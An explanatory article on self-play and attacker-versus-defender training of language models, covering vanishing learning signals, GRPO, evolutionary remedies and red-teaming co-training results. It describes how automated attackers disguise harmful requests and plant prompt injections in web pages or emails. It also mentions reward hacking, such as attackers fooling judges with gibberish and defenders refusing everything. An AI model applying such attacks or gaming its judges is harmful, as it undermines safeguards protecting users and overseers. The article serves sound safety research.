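# Keeping the learning signal alive in self-play and attacker-versus-defender training

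## Two sides that train each other

In self-play and attacker-versus-defender training, a machine learning program improves by competing against an opponent that is also learning. The program, called an agent, may be a backgammon player, a simulated wrestler or a language model. Researchers developed the approach on board games and now also use it to make language models harder to misuse. One model searches for inputs that make a second model misbehave, and the second learns to withstand them. Neither side needs a teacher, because each generates training problems for the other. But those problems are only as useful as the opponent that produces them, and training can continue for a long time without either side improving.

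### Policies, rewards and the learning signal

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action an agent could take, given what the agent observes. A backgammon program observes the board and chooses a legal move, and a language model observes the text so far and chooses the next piece of text. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the numbers inside it.

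Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train an agent using rewards, which are numbers that score how well the agent did. These methods make actions that led to high rewards more probable and actions that led to low rewards less probable. The reward often arrives late. A backgammon player, for example, learns the result only at the end of the game, after fifty or so moves, and then has to work out which moves were responsible for it. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) calls this difficulty the temporal credit assignment problem.

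Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it learns by comparing the rewards for different attempts. Suppose a language model answers the same request eight times, and five answers score 1 while three score 0. Training can then reinforce whatever distinguishes the five. If all eight score 0, the rewards give no basis for preferring one answer over another. The learning signal is the part of the reward that differs between attempts and so indicates which behavior to reinforce.

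### One game, or two different jobs

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Tesauro's backgammon program is a pure case because one network chose the moves for both White and Black. Many researchers also use the word when two separate agents learn against each other in the same run, and this wider sense is more useful here.

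In attacker-versus-defender training, the two sides have different jobs. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) describes games in which both sides have the same job and games in which their jobs differ, played by simulated bodies in a three-dimensional world. In the sumo game, each agent tries to knock the other down or push it out of the ring. In the penalty shootout, one agent kicks and the other guards the goal, so each needs its own policy.

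When the two sides have different jobs, one job can also be harder than the other. In *Rules of Engagement*, a doctoral thesis on populations of programs that evolve by competing, Cartlidge (2004) notes that when pursuers and evaders develop together, evading is often much easier at the start.

With language models, the attacker earns reward for causing failures, and the defender earns it for avoiding them while still doing its task. Updating both in the same run is called co-training, and developers set it up in several ways. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model for both roles, with different instructions for each. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) uses two models and updates them in turns, ten training steps at a time. OpenAI's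 GPT-Red is an attacker that trains against a collection of defenders, in what *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes as the largest safety training run on record.

### One round of red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, one round goes like this:

1. The attacker receives a seed request from a stored collection. Some seeds ask for something harmful, such as destructive software. Others are harmless requests of similar form.
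2. The attacker rewrites the seed. A harmful request should come out looking more innocent with its purpose intact, and a harmless one should come out looking suspicious while staying harmless.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten request and replies. Both roles reason in private before they write, and neither has access to the other's reasoning.
4. A judge labels the exchange on three points: whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.
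5. The training program turns the labels into rewards and updates the model in both roles.

The defender gains a fixed reward for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount otherwise. For both, the attacker's reward is equal and opposite, so the attacker can also gain by provoking a needless refusal. The attacker earns a separate bonus for keeping the seed's original purpose. Without this bonus, it might turn every harmless seed into a harmful request, and the defender would get no practice at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

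GPT-Red's rounds mostly concern prompt injection, an attack that puts unauthorized instructions into a model's input, such as in a web page or email the model reads while working for someone else. The training program picks a task and one place in the material the defender will read. The attacker writes text for that place, tests drafts on the defender, and submits a final version. Automatic checks give zero reward to any submission that breaks the rules, for example by altering material a real outsider could not reach. The defender then resumes its task with the planted text in its input.

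The judge is the model or program that decides who won an exchange and assigns the rewards. Bullwinkel and colleagues use another language model, GPT-4.1, to score each exchange from 0 to 1 against written criteria. In some of GPT-Red's simpler tasks, the judge is ordinary code that checks, for example, whether the defender revealed a PIN it was told to keep secret. Code is safer where it can be used, because both sides train on the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes.

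Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, which is the share of either attacks or attack goals that make the defender fail. These two rates can differ greatly. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as a success if at least one attack on it works, so their rate rises with the number of tries. If each attack has a one in ten chance of working, ten independent tries per goal will succeed at least once on about 65% of the goals. It is therefore close to meaningless to compare attack success rates between papers without checking how many tries each attacker had.

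### The game underneath

Game theory supplies three terms for contests like these, and a penalty kick is enough to explain them. The kicker shoots left or right, and the goalkeeper dives left or right (both as the kicker sees it). Assume that a dive to the correct side always saves the shot and a dive to the wrong side never does. The table gives the kicker's payoff:

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
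|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots left** | −1 | +1 |
| **Kicker shoots right** | +1 | −1 |

The goalkeeper's payoff is the same number with the sign reversed, so the two payoffs always add up to zero. Such a game is called zero-sum.

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest average payoff, given what the opponent is doing. If the goalkeeper dives left with probability *q*, the kicker's average payoff is (−1)·*q* + (+1)·(1 − *q*) = 1 − 2*q* for shooting left and 2*q* − 1 for shooting right. Against a goalkeeper who dives left 70% of the time, these payoffs are −0.4 and +0.4, so the best response is to shoot right every time.

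In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The only equilibrium in this game is for both players to choose left and right with equal probability. When *q* = ½, both shots have an average payoff of zero, so the kicker has nothing to exploit. The same holds for the goalkeeper when the kicker chooses evenly. Liu and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a defender at the equilibrium of their red-teaming game would answer every prompt safely.

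Ordinary training may not reach an equilibrium, because each update moves a learner toward a better response to its current opponent. If the goalkeeper favors the left, the kicker learns to shoot right. The goalkeeper then learns to dive right, the kicker switches to the left, and the cycle may continue forever.

In practice, training games are also often not zero-sum. In the sumo game of Bansal and colleagues, both agents lose 1,000 points for a draw. In GPT-Red's tasks, neither side may win if the defender ignores the planted instructions but fails to do what the user asked.

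### Why people train this way

The main attraction of training two sides against each other is that the difficulty adjusts itself. Bansal and colleagues argue that an environment full of agents at the learner's level always presents the right challenge, however weak or strong the learner is. As the opponents improve, the tasks get harder without anyone having to design them.

A fixed collection of exercises does not have this property. Developers have long trained language models on stored attacks written by people or by other models. Wallace and colleagues point out that these collections are limited in size, so a model soon fits their particular patterns and remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. In a controlled comparison, they also trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model told to attack, a fixed model that could test its drafts on the defender,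 and a model that learned alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The result covers only attacks in which a message tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and deployed models face other kinds as well.

Self-play is nearly as old as machine learning. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) described a program that learned to play better than its author in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, partly by playing a copy of itself. Tesauro's TD-Gammon started with random backgammon moves and eventually came within a point of a former world champion over 40 games. In 2017, after three days of self-play and without seeing any human games of Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

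### Four ways the signal fails

The argument for self-adjusting difficulty assumes opponents of comparable strength, which the method does not guarantee. Even evenly matched opponents can learn very little from each other. Four kinds of failure need to be distinguished, because a fix for one may not help with another.

A chess beginner who plays only a grandmaster loses every game, whether they open slightly better or slightly worse, so they cannot tell which opening to keep. The grandmaster learns nothing either. This is disengagement, in which one side wins so often that outcomes no longer distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Cartlidge describes how selection in evolving populations then becomes effectively random and harmful mutations accumulate on both sides. Among language models, the defender tends to be the stronger side. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started co-training without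 first training the attacker, the defender came to dominate. They attribute this to weak attacks being easier to deflect than new ones are to invent.

When training cycles, the learners still get a signal, but its direction keeps changing. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, trace cycling to games in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each change of strategy is a real improvement against the current opponent, but after enough changes the population is back where it started. Cartlidge's everyday example is a school system that moves money into languages because the country lacks linguists, finds a few years later that it lacks scientists, and moves the money back.

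In red-teaming, attack collapse happens when the attacker narrows onto one or a few kinds of attack, so the defender's training covers no others. Some of these attacks succeed and others fail, so the defender still has plenty to learn from, but it improves only against those kinds, like a goalkeeper whose only practice partner always shoots low and to the left. Attack collapse seems to happen easily. In preliminary runs with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker settle on a narrow class of strategies.

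Finally, training can reward the wrong behavior. A defender that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so a judge that checked only for harm would give it a perfect score. This is a degenerate win, which earns reward without the ability that training was meant to produce. Harmless seed requests are included so that refusing everything lowers the defender's reward, but other degenerate wins are possible, and the score may not reveal them. Cartlidge imagines two chess players who alternate colors and deliberately lose every game they play as Black. Each wins half the games, the same record that two strong players might have after an honest match.

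## Why learning stops when one side nearly always wins

When a defender blocks 999 of every 1,000 attacks, the two sides are disengaged, and neither has much to learn from. Shi, Xie and Li (2025) call this state detachment in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, and other researchers write of a missing gradient. The gradient is the direction and size of the change to a policy that would raise its average reward fastest.

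### The slope of the win rate

Take a learner whose whole policy is a single number, θ, with higher values meaning more skill against the present opponent. Suppose its probability of winning is a logistic function of θ, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, the average reward is simply *p*, and training climbs the slope of this curve. Differentiating gives

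d*p*/dθ = e^(−θ) / (1 + e^(−θ))² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The slope is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the learner's probability of winning. It is 0.25 when the learner wins half its games, 0.09 when it wins a tenth and about 0.01 when it wins a hundredth. The opponent wins with probability 1 − *p*, which gives it the same slope, so the slope shrinks for both sides as one side wins more of the games.

A learner that starts far behind has to cross the flattest part of the curve first. If its steps are small and proportional to the slope, and the opponent doesn't change, going from a 1% win rate to 50% takes about eight times as long as going from 10% to 50%. In co-training the opponent changes too, so the learner may never reach 50%.

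Real policies with billions of parameters behave in much the same way. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for an input is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its reward, the typical distance of rewards from their average, is small. For a game with rewards of 0 and 1, that standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The result holds whatever the average reward is, so a model that always fails gets as little signal as one that always succeeds. The usual optimizers rescale the update for a whole batch at once, so inputs with nearly constant rewards still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

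### Groups of attempts with the same result

Bullwinkel and colleagues train their attacker and defender with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and then reinforce whatever beats the prediction. The critic is typically as large as the policy. GRPO does without it, as *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, and compares attempts with one another instead. The policy makes *G* attempts at the same prompt, the judge gives them rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, and each attempt *i* receives an advantage:

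*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A separate penalty usually keeps the policy close to a reference model, often the model training started from.

When all *G* rewards are equal, the numerators and the denominator are all zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in that case, so the group has no effect. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that only the penalty then remains, and the penalty contains no information about how to win.

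How often this happens depends on the win rate. If attempts succeed independently with probability *p*, all of them win with probability *p*^G and all of them lose with probability (1 − *p*)^G. The share of wasted groups is therefore *p*^G + (1 − *p*)^G, a formula that *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) also uses. For groups of eight:

| Win probability *p* | Slope *p*(1 − *p*) | Groups with eight equal rewards |
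|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 99% |

Win rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 produce the same shares of wasted groups as 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, respectively. With eight attempts per group, most groups are wasted once the win rate falls below about 8.3%. The same problem occurs in training without an opponent. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that, when models trained on problems with checkable answers, 85% of groups carried no gradient at the worst point of training, leaving the policy effectively frozen.

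Larger groups are only a partial fix. At a 1% win rate, 53% of groups of 64 still contain no wins, and a group of 64 takes eight times as much compute as a group of eight.

An average win rate can also hide the problem. Suppose an attacker succeeds 99% of the time on half of its goals and 1% of the time on the other half. Its overall win rate is 50%, yet 92% of its groups are wasted, because each group contains attempts at a single goal and those attempts usually all succeed or all fail. Whenever prompts vary in difficulty, more groups are wasted than if every prompt had the average win rate.

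### A rare signal, and a noisy one

The few remaining useful groups can still produce large updates. When one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. The lone success gets an advantage of (7/8)/(√7/8) = √7, or about 2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. In a group with four successes and four failures, the advantages are +1 and −1.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows how these advantages combine into one update. If *k* of the *G* attempts at a prompt succeed, the update for that prompt is the difference between the average successful and the average failed attempt (as directions in which to change the policy), multiplied by the group's standard deviation, √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. In a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.33 for one success and reaches its maximum of 0.5 for an even split,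 so a group with one success has about two thirds of the maximum weight. Learning is slow at a 1% win rate because only about one group in 13 has any weight.

Learning from lone successes is also unreliable. Standard GRPO gives every piece of text in an attempt the same advantage, so it reinforces everything else in the winning attempt along with the part that worked, and the group has no second success to help tell them apart. The judge's mistakes also matter more when successes are rare. If an attacker truly succeeds once in 100 attempts, and the judge wrongly passes one failed attack in 100, about half of the apparent successes are errors. An attacker can then learn to fool the judge, even with gibberish.

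Many judges give scores between 0 and 1 instead of a plain win or loss, which makes exact ties rarer. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Seven scores of 0 and one of 0.02 produce almost exactly the same advantages as seven scores of 0 and one of 1, even if the 0.02 is only noise in the judge's scoring. A disengaged run with graded scores may therefore keep making normal-sized updates with no consistent direction.

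Some developers drop the division. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that prompts with many failures and a few successes then count for less, though they may be the ones worth learning from. Other developers keep sampling until a group contains both successes and failures, or skip prompts that they expect to be uninformative. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists both fixes, among others. At a 1% win rate, resampling takes about 13 groups, or just over 100 attempts, to produce one usable group.

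### Counting ones

Researchers in evolutionary computing encountered disengagement long before anyone trained language models this way. Their programs improve by selection, in which the better ones in a population are copied with small random changes, or mutations, and the worse ones are discarded. Watson and Pollack devised number games simple enough to show what goes wrong when two such populations compete. *Caring versus Sharing*, by Cartlidge and Bullock, adapts one of these games, called counting ones.

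Cartlidge and Bullock use two populations of 25, which they call hosts and parasites. Each individual is a string of 100 binary digits, all zeros at the start, and the aim is to evolve strings with as many ones as possible. An individual plays five random members of the other population. The string with more ones wins a point, and in a draw each gets half a point. To choose each parent, the program picks five individuals and copies the one with the best score. Each digit of the copy then has a 3% chance of mutating.

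The parasites have an advantage because their mutated digits become ones 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the hosts. The experimenters can measure exactly how good each string is by counting its ones, but selection depends only on wins and losses.

In a typical run, both populations improved quickly and came close to the maximum number of ones between generations 100 and 150. Then every parasite began to beat every host. All parasites had a perfect score and all hosts scored zero, so selection could not favor any individual over others in its population. Scores began to differ again after about 25 generations, but were uniform again from generation 250 to generation 500. During these periods of uniform scores, the parasites drifted down to about 75 ones and the hosts to about 50, the levels that mutation alone would produce.

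At a mutation rate of 3%, a population drifts 3% of the remaining distance to its resting level each generation, so hosts that had reached 95 ones would be down to about 60 after 50 generations. Once both populations have settled, the typical gap between a parasite and a host is 25 ones, or nearly four standard deviations of the difference between two such strings. Recovery then depends on a run of lucky mutations, which can occasionally close the gap. In his thesis, Cartlidge also tried a stronger bias, with 90% of parasite mutations producing a one, which widens the gap to 40 ones, or nearly seven standard deviations. Those populations disengaged within 50 generations and did not recover.

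Larger populations and more opponents per individual made disengagement less common but did not eliminate it. Cartlidge also replaced the evolving parasites with random strings, drawn afresh each generation. Most of these were so strong or so weak that all hosts got the same result against them, but a few were close enough in strength to separate better hosts from worse ones. Hosts that evolved against the random strings averaged about 60 ones, which is poor but better than the 50 that disengaged hosts averaged, so training against a learning opponent that has got too far ahead can be worse than training against one that never learns.

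Cartlidge attributes the separation to selection itself. When parasites win nearly everything, better hosts can be identified only by their results against the few parasites that sometimes lose. Those parasites also have the lowest scores, so they leave few descendants. The next generation contains more parasites that beat everyone, which makes the hosts even harder to rank. If the populations come back together by chance, the same pressure separates them again. Simply rewarding wins therefore removes the opponents the losing side most needs. Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy, reduced virulence, rewards parasites for winning somewhat less often than they could.

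Individuals can also tie when the populations are closer than this. Cartlidge distinguishes full disengagement, where no current opponents could separate the individuals, from a contingent form, where the opponents drawn fail to separate them but others in the same population would. The contingent form is much milder, since drawing different opponents is enough to end it.

The loss of signal carries over to neural networks, but the decay afterwards may not. Mutation keeps changing the strings after selection has stopped, whereas a GRPO group with equal rewards produces no change except through the penalty that pulls the model toward the reference model. A disengaged language model is therefore more likely to stay the same than to get worse. But if other rewards keep changing the same network, nothing protects the skills it learned from the contest.

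### A loss that does not go flat

Bullwinkel and colleagues liken their attacker and defender to the two networks in a generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network, the generator, produces artificial samples, such as images. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability *D* that a sample is real. Training pushes the generator to raise *D* for its samples and the discriminator to lower it. Early in training the generator's images are usually bad, so the discriminator wins easily.

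In the original formulation the generator minimizes log(1 − *D*). Let *D* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)), where *a* is the discriminator's raw score for a generated sample. The same calculus as before gives

d/d*a* log(1 − *D*) = −*D*

When the discriminator is winning, *D* is close to zero, and so is this slope. The generator gets the weakest push exactly when it most needs to improve. The common remedy is to minimize −log *D*, the non-saturating loss. Its slope is

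d/d*a* (−log *D*) = −(1 − *D*)

At *D* = 0.01, the original loss has a slope of −0.01 and the non-saturating loss has a slope of −0.99. Both losses fall as *D* rises, so both train the generator to raise *D*, but the non-saturating loss gives it a much stronger gradient.

An attacker could try the same trick and maximize log *p* instead of *p*. In the one-parameter model, the slope would be 1 − *p*, which stays close to 1 for a learner that nearly always loses. But this slope is hard to measure. A generator can use the discriminator's exact output to tell a *D* of 0.001 from a *D* of 0.002 and calculate which change to the image would raise *D*. An attacker usually observes only whether an attack worked, so if eight attacks all fail, it has eight zeros and can't tell from them which attack came closest to working.

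GRPO partly applies the same remedy by dividing by the standard deviation. In very large groups, this changes the slope of the one-parameter model from *p*(1 − *p*) to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which at a 1% win rate is about 0.1 instead of 0.01. The attacker then learns more from its successes, but the division doesn't produce any. The attacker still needs either some wins or a judge that scores near misses higher than hopeless attempts.

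Even the non-saturating loss guarantees only a strong gradient at the discriminator's raw score. That gradient still has to pass back through the discriminator to the image, and if the score barely changes when the image does, the generator learns very little.

### An even contest with nothing to learn

A win rate near 50% does not guarantee that there is anything to learn, although everything so far seems to recommend it. A player guessing the toss of a fair coin wins half the time and cannot learn to do better.

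Suppose the guesser says heads with probability *q* and the coin lands heads with probability *h*. The guesser wins with probability *qh* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *h*), which has slope 2*h* − 1 in *q*. For a fair coin, the slope is zero for every *q*. The formula *p*(1 − *p*) does not apply because it requires the win rate to depend on the learner's skill, and with a fair coin it doesn't.

GRPO would keep updating the policy even if wins and losses were random. With even odds, 99.2% of groups of eight guesses contain both wins and losses, so nearly every group produces a full-sized update. These updates point in random directions and average out to zero, so the policy drifts randomly. Very few groups would count as wasted, so the run would look healthy by that measure. Something similar could happen in red-teaming if a judge ruled on borderline replies more or less at random.

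A learning signal therefore requires rewards that differ between attempts in ways that depend on what the learner did. During training, it is easy to check whether rewards differ, but harder to check whether those differences depend on the learner's actions.

Cartlidge extends the coin example to a population of guessers playing against a population of coin tossers. If half of the guessers always say heads and the other half always say tails, each wins about half of its games against fair coins. They score the same as guessers who choose at random, but each would lose most of its games against a tosser that favors the other side. Cartlidge calls this collusive disengagement. He produced it in a more complex matching game, in which individuals shared the credit for beating an opponent with everyone else who beat it. The hosts split into two groups of specialists that together won about half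 of their contests, and the populations stayed that way.

Rewarding individuals whose opponents get widely varying scores against them does not always prevent disengagement. Ashlock and colleagues tried this, but it failed because the individuals that produced the most variation typically posed little challenge, as reported in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014).

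### Which side gets ahead

Neither attackers nor defenders have a permanent advantage. One side can get ahead because its job is easier, at least at first. Cartlidge and Bullock give the example of sorting programs that evolve against lists that are hard to sort. Early on, it is easier to find a difficult list than a sorting program that is difficult to defeat.

Such an advantage may depend on small details of the task. Evaders often have an easier start than pursuers, but in a simulated predator-prey chase by Gomes and colleagues, the predators did better. With ordinary selection, the best predators caught their prey in 88% of test chases on average, while the best prey escaped in only 50% of theirs. Both had the same top speed, but the predator could see the prey at any distance within a narrow field of view, while the prey could sense only what was within 5 centimeters. This difference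 in sensing probably explains much of the gap.

Starting skill can reverse the advantage. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' work, the defender dominated an untrained attacker but struggled at first against a trained one, which earned high rewards at the beginning of co-training. The defender then caught up, and both sides' rewards fluctuated until they settled after around 500 steps. Learning speed also matters, because a side that improves faster can pull ahead even when the two start out evenly matched. Shi and colleagues list mismatched rates of evolution as one of two common triggers of detachment, along with the flat gradient itself.

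The definition of a win can also affect the win rate, even if neither side's skill changes. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' scheme, the attacker earns a substantial reward only if the reply is on topic and either harmful or detailed. The scheme multiplies the judge's scores on its written criteria, so a near-zero score on one keeps the reward low regardless of the others. A more lenient rule would give a weak attacker more reward to learn from, but it would also reward attacks that achieve less.

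Finally, one side may have nothing left to learn. Cartlidge gives the example of a poker player who has learned to reveal nothing by voice or gesture. Opponents then gain nothing from trying to read the player, and their skill at it may decay, but a slip would still put the player at a disadvantage if an opponent could read it. A defender without exploitable faults would leave its attacker in the same position. An attacker too weak to find existing faults also gets only zero rewards, so rewards alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

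## Helping the weaker side win often enough to learn

A contest can become one-sided because one job is easier, one side starts out more skilled or learns faster, or the rules make wins too rare for the weaker side. The right remedy depends on the cause. Developers can handicap the stronger side, train the weaker side first, change how often each side is updated, or give partial credit for attempts that nearly succeed. Most of the evidence on handicaps comes from evolutionary computing, while most of it on the other three remedies comes from language-model red-teaming.

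### Rewarding parasites that sometimes lose

Reduced virulence suits contests where one side has an easier job than the other. Cartlidge and Bullock first proposed it in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002). The idea comes from biology, where a parasite that harms its host too badly may not survive long enough to reproduce.

Each parasite gets a score *x*, which is its number of wins divided by the number won by the best parasite of that generation. Its fitness, which determines its chance of reproducing, is

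*f*(*x*) = 2*x*/*v* − *x*²/*v*²

Here *v* is the virulence, a setting between 0.5 and 1. The formula equals 1 − ((*x* − *v*)/*v*)², so fitness is highest at *x* = *v* and falls on either side. When *v* = 1, more wins always mean higher fitness, as in ordinary selection.

Suppose *v* = 0.75 and the best parasite beats all five hosts it faces. It has *x* = 1 and a fitness of about 0.89. A parasite that beats four hosts has a fitness above 0.99, and one that beats three has 0.96. Both are now more likely to reproduce than the unbeaten parasite, so parasites that separate better hosts from worse ones stay in the population.

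In the counting-ones game, the populations stayed engaged throughout and kept a high number of ones when *v* was 0.75 from the start. In the run that had disengaged twice, switching to *v* = 0.75 at generation 250 prevented the second disengagement. Timing matters because if every parasite wins every game, they all have *x* = 1 and the formula gives them the same fitness.

The handicap also helped in the matching game, where hosts that shared credit for their wins had split into two groups of specialists. With *v* = 0.5, a parasite was rewarded most when it won half as often as the most successful parasite. This moved parasites away from the stalemate and made them easier to match, and the hosts then evolved into generalists.

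But parasites that evolve to lose some games are imperfect opponents. Cartlidge and Bullock found that low virulence (*v*) kept the populations engaged but tended to stop them from reaching the best solutions. More one-sided games need a lower *v*, and the best value changes during a run.

Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud (2011), in *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization*, automated the choice of *v*. Their program lowers *v* when the population's average score is above a target and raises it when the average is below. With their recommended settings, the target is 0.56, and *v* would fall from 1 to 0.75 in about 50 generations if the population averaged 0.96. The method was more efficient than keeping *v* fixed in tests on maze navigation and on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order.

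### Replacing the strongest with the weakest

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, describe a handicap with no settings to tune. After each generation, the program calculates δ, the difference between the two populations' average scores. If δ has grown since the previous generation, the program replaces κ individuals in each population of *n*:

κ = *n*·δ^(1/δ), rounded up

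Copies of the κ worst individuals replace the κ best in the stronger population, while copies of the κ best replace the κ worst in the weaker one. The program then subtracts δ from every score in the stronger population and adds it to every score in the weaker one, keeping all scores between 0 and 1. If parasites win 75% of games and hosts win 25%, then δ = 0.5. For populations of 25, the formula gives 25 × 0.5² = 6.25, which rounds up to seven replacements.

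When κ exceeds half the population, the best and worst groups overlap and some replacements have no effect. At δ = 1, when disengagement is complete, nothing changes, so this method also has to be applied before then.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared substitution with adaptive virulence in a version of counting ones, using 50 combinations of mutation bias and 50 runs of each. Substitution kept the populations engaged in every run for 38 of the combinations, compared with 12 for adaptive virulence. Substitution had some advantage in this comparison, because the settings for adaptive virulence came from shorter runs and a narrower range of mutation biases.

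Better engagement did not produce better hosts. Substitution found a perfect host in at least 40 of the 50 runs for 20 combinations, and adaptive virulence did so for 21. Substitution also made the populations fluctuate, as unusually strong parasites appeared, multiplied and then vanished all at once. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge think this pattern could cause sudden disengagement in more realistic tasks.

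Handicaps have a more serious drawback in red-teaming, where an attack that always works is the most valuable discovery. Both methods make such an attack less likely to survive. The defender may then never train against its worst weakness, and its win rate will look better than it should. If the defender is the stronger side, a handicap would reward it for sometimes giving in, even though it is the model developers intend to release. Strengthening the attacker instead avoids both problems.

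### Training the attacker first

A warm start trains one side alone before co-training begins. The one-parameter model of the win rate shows why this can help. Let the attacker have skill *a* and the defender skill *d*, and let the attacker win with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)))

Each update raises the learner's skill in proportion to the slope *p*(1 − *p*), which is the same for both sides. If both sides take the same number of equal-sized steps, the attacker's skill *a* and the defender's skill *d* rise together and the gap between them stays the same, so an attacker that starts with a 1% win rate stays at 1% however long training lasts. The attacker can catch up if the defender is frozen, so that only the attacker trains.

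Bullwinkel and colleagues use a warm start in AdvGRPO, their co-training method published in June 2026. They first train the attacker against a frozen GPT-4.1, then co-train it against a smaller defender, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. During the warm start, their 7-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 on held-out harmful goals rose from about 16% to 72.5%, using one message per goal.

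Part of the difficulty is that safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks. Removing the refusals is not enough, because the attacker still has to learn which attacks work. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two models stripped of their refusals, and with one message per goal, the models succeeded on only 14% and 22.5% of the same goals.

### Partial credit for failed attacks

A warm start can itself stall if nearly every attack fails. AdvGRPO therefore gives the attacker more than one reward, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack reward measures how far the defender's reply achieves the harmful goal. The prompt reward scores the attack's text: whether it keeps to the goal, follows the assigned strategy and makes sense. Eight failed attacks can therefore still receive different rewards. Attackers that reason before writing get a third reward for reasoning that is concise and committed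 to the task. For one such attacker, this reward began near zero because the model's reasoning kept leading it to abandon the task, but recovered after about ten training steps.

The defender's reward for a harmful goal is 1 minus the attack reward. On harmless requests, it earns a helpfulness score instead.

Simply adding the attacker's rewards together can drown out the one that matters most. Consider four attacks on the same goal, of which only the last makes any progress:

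| Attack | Attack reward | Prompt reward | Advantage if the rewards are added first | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.99 | +0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.17 | −1.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.99 | +0.42 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.81 | +0.73 |

If the program adds the rewards before normalizing them, the prompt reward dominates because it varies more, and training discourages the only attack that made any progress. AdvGRPO instead uses the GRPO formula to normalize each reward separately within the group, then adds the results with chosen weights. With equal weights, the fourth attack gets the largest advantage. Finally, AdvGRPO rescales the totals across the whole batch.

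Dividing by the standard deviation still magnifies noise, so the fourth attack would rank highest even if its 0.1 were a judging error. An attacker can also raise the prompt reward by writing text that looks like a good attack but never works. For example, attackers answered the harmful request themselves often enough that the program now sets the prompt reward to zero when it detects formatting typical of an answer.

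### How often each side is updated

AdvGRPO trains the attacker and defender in alternating turns of ten steps. Each side faces a fixed opponent during its turn, but both receive the same number of updates. In the one-parameter model, this leaves an existing gap almost unchanged. Closing it would take an unequal ratio of updates. With two attacker updates for every defender update, the gap would close as fast, per defender update, as if the defender weren't learning at all.

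An unequal update ratio is suitable when one side learns faster. It does little for an attacker that never wins, because extra updates without a learning signal teach it nothing. The published ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a method at a time) do not test unequal ratios for AdvGRPO or the two similar methods discussed below. These methods also keep their schedules fixed, whereas adaptive virulence responds to the current scores.

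### What the AdvGRPO ablation supports

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the full method and three variants for 300 co-training steps each, with three runs per version. One variant added the rewards together before normalizing them. Another switched sides after every step instead of every ten. The third started from an untrained attacker. The table gives the attack success rate against the defender on three collections of stored attacks, as the mean and standard deviation over the three runs. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests rewritten using tactics modeled on real conversations, DAN contains jailbreak prompts that users shared online, and HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests.

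| Version | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% | 4.9 ± 1.2% |
| Rewards added first | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% | 5.9 ± 5.0% |
| Switching every step | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% | 6.0 ± 1.8% |
| No warm start | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% | 7.1 ± 1.5% |

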